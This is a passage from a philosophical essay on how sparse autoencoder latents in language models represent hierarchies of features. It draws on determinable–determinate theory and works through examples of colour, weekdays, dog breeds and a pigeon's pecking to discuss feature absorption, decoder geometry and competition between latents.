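Monday is almost as clear an example of a determinate, because it specifies the day of the week by its place in the cycle, and only days of the week have such a place. But the broader latent that Cao and colleagues found responds to "morning" and "today" as well as to weekdays. A time can be both Monday and morning, just as a colour can be both red and dark, and the day that "today" refers to depends on when someone uses the word. So an SAE can have a latent for a true determinate under a broader latent that mixes several ways of specifying a time.

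Commas are a harder case. Cao and colleagues describe the latents left after splitting as detecting things like "punctuation mark and comma". Taken literally, "punctuation mark" is redundant, because a comma in a sentence is already one. But we can separate a comma's function from its shape, since the same shape groups digits in "1,000". This makes genus and species the better description. Commas, semicolons and full stops arguably form a scale of increasingly strong breaks, which would suggest that they are determinates, but a question mark has no place of its own on that scale because it ends a sentence just as a full stop does.

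A corgi fits the textbook definition of a species imperfectly. Short legs and Welsh origin are independent of being a dog, but no list of such traits defines the breed, and its ancestry already involves dogs. Johnson's point about seed leaves also applies, since every dog has some leg length and "corgi" partly specifies that length. The strongest reason to deny that "corgi" is a determinate of "dog" is that a mongrel is a dog of no breed, whereas everything coloured has some particular colour.

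Most of the evidence on absorption comes from the pair "begins with S" and "short", which is one of the least like colour and red. Being the word "short" is not a specific way of beginning with S. The relation is closer to Johnson's "Plato is a man", in which an individual has a property. If we treat "being an occurrence of 'short'" as a property, it combines the first letter with four other letters and a meaning. Words that don't begin with S can share these other parts, as "what" shares the second letter and "brief" shares much of the meaning. The first-letter experiment can still show absorption, which requires only that the narrower feature implies the broader one, but it can't show how an SAE treats a determinable.

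Tennis rackets fail the first test for being a determinate of tennis, because a racket in a shop window involves no tennis. Grandien and colleagues deliberately include this pair in their hierarchies, which cover both "tennis is a sport" and a racket as a specific aspect of tennis. They require only that the child typically imply the parent, so a graph could meet all their requirements without any child being a determinate of its parent.

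### The objection from addition

In a faithful code, one latent writes a direction for "animal" and another writes a direction for whatever "dog" adds, which looks like a genus plus a differentia. If a model represented "red" the same way, the second direction would seem to complete Searle's sentence, and scarlet, red and colour would turn out to be conjunctions after all.

The geometry seems to strengthen the objection. Among pairs with full coverage in a Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues measured an average absolute cosine of 0.044 between the two decoder directions, so they are nearly perpendicular. The two directions can also be added in either order, just as Leibniz's genus and differentia can be interchanged. The argument that we can't take colour away from red, which Massin also makes according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems to fail in activation space, where one subtraction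 removes the broader feature.

One possible reply is that addition is a fact about the vehicle, and the content (the property the vehicle represents) may have a different structure. For example, the numeral "12" consists of a "1" and a "2", but the number twelve does not consist of one and two.

SAEs give a more direct reason to separate the structure of a property from the structure of a decoder direction. In the faithful code, the dog latent fires on all and only dogs, but it adds only the difference between the "animal" and "dog" vectors. Its decoder direction suggests that it represents a differentia, or what distinguishes dogs from other animals, while its firings suggest that it represents the whole property of being a dog. In the absorbing code, which is equally accurate, the latent with the same firings adds the whole "dog" vector. If decoder directions determined the structure of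 a property, "dog" would be a genus plus a differentia in one SAE and a single unit in the other.

Shades of grey are an example of the same mismatch in the encoder. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else only if one flat boundary can. Suppose a model places shades of grey along a straight line from black to white. One boundary can separate black from the rest, but mid-grey has other shades on both sides, so no single latent can fire only on mid-grey. Two latents can identify it together if one fires on everything darker than light grey and the other on everything lighter than dark grey, because only mid-grey activates both.

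Mid-grey would then need a conjunction of latents while black would need only one, although both are determinates of the same determinable. The number of latents would reflect where each shade lies on the line. If the model arranged the shades in a circle, as it does with weekdays, a single boundary could separate any shade from the rest. Orthogonality is no better as a guide to independence, because Park and colleagues' definition makes the step from parent to child orthogonal to the parent in every hierarchy, including colour and red.

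Determination may allow addition even at the level of properties. According to the encyclopedia, Armstrong's 1997 account explained the resemblance between lengths by the unit lengths they share, so that a longer length includes a shorter one as a part. Critics objected that this could not cover every determinable. Jessica Wilson's causal-power account is also additive, since scarlet has all the powers of red and some others. She requires that the extra powers not make up a property of their own. "Red triangle" fails this condition because its powers beyond those of red belong to being a triangle.

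Wilson's condition suggests that subtracting the parent's vector from the narrower feature's should leave a difference that represents a property of its own in a conjunction or a textbook species, but not in a case of determination. One sign of such a property would be that the same difference occurs between other features with the same meaning. If "puppy" minus "dog" is close to "kitten" minus "cat", the difference represents something like youth, which doesn't depend on dogs. The four vectors then form a parallelogram, and *The Geometry of Concepts* reports finding such parallelograms among SAE latents.

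A parallelogram alone would not distinguish a differentia from determination, because the dimensions of a determinable can produce one too. For example, "dark red" minus "red" might well equal "dark blue" minus "blue". But this kind of darkness applies only to colours, while youth applies to dogs, cats and people. A researcher would therefore have to add the difference, or step, to vectors from outside the family and see whether it still had a consistent effect. The step would fit a differentia if it worked everywhere, and determination if it worked only within the family.

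If the reply means that facts about encoding never bear on the structure of content, then no experiment on a network could support either side, and we could classify the six pairs only by our own concepts. The subtraction test avoids this problem by checking how the model uses the vector left after subtraction. Until someone runs the test on colours or weekdays, addition is compatible with both determination and a genus–species relation.

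### Do parent and child latents compete?

Yablo thought it a truism that scarlet and red do not compete to make Sophie the pigeon peck. Latents behave differently.

Suppose a network controlled Sophie's pecking and represented a scarlet patch as p + c, where p stands for "red" and c for what "scarlet" adds. The directions are orthogonal and have length 1. An SAE with one latent for each colour could divide the work in several ways:

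| | Red latent writes | Scarlet latent writes | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful code | p | c | p + c | 0 |
| Absorbing code | nothing | p + c | p + c | 0 |
| Both write "red" | p | p + c | 2p + c | 1 |

The last row most closely matches the real case, in which the scarlet patch is fully red and each property is enough to make Sophie peck. Scarlet and red can share a power, so counting both does not double it. Latents can't share a contribution in this way, because the decoder adds up what each one contributes. If two latents both contribute p, the output contains p twice.

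The scarlet and red latents therefore have to divide a fixed amount of "red" between them. For the reconstruction to stay exact, the red latent must leave out whatever share the scarlet latent supplies. The two compete in a fairly strict sense, and soft absorption is an intermediate division, where each supplies part of the "red". A TopK rule adds a second form of competition by limiting how many latents can be active at once.

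The pressure for sparsity favours the absorbing code because that code leaves out the determinable wherever the determinate alone would suffice. Gillett and Rives reject determinables for much the same reason.

The faithful code avoids this rivalry, but it doesn't match Yablo's picture either. Scarlet alone is enough to make Sophie peck, but if her pecking depends on p, a scarlet latent that writes only c is not enough. The red latent has to supply p. Each latent produces part of the effect, and neither contains the other's part.

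This competition need not exist in the network. The network's activation vector contains p once, and later layers receive that vector with no record of which latent would have written which part. The competition appears only when a researcher replaces the vector with a sum of latents and asks what each one does. If the researcher switched off the red latent in the absorbing code, Sophie would still peck at scarlet patches, because the scarlet latent also writes "red". The researcher might then wrongly conclude that redness played no part.

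Removing p from the whole vector, instead of switching off one latent, avoids the mistake but creates another problem. For a red triangle, this leaves a vector for a triangle, which the network often processes. But removing p from the vector for a scarlet patch leaves only c, which would have to represent something scarlet but not red. No input could be like that, so the network's response to c alone is weak evidence about what redness normally does.

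Replacing one determinate with another limits the test to possible cases. A researcher could replace the scarlet vector with the crimson vector, and then with the navy vector. If Sophie pecked after the first replacement but not the second, redness would explain her behaviour better than scarlet does. The equivalent for a language model would be to replace "corgi" with "poodle" and then with "cat", and to check which of its answers about dogs in general stay the same after each change.
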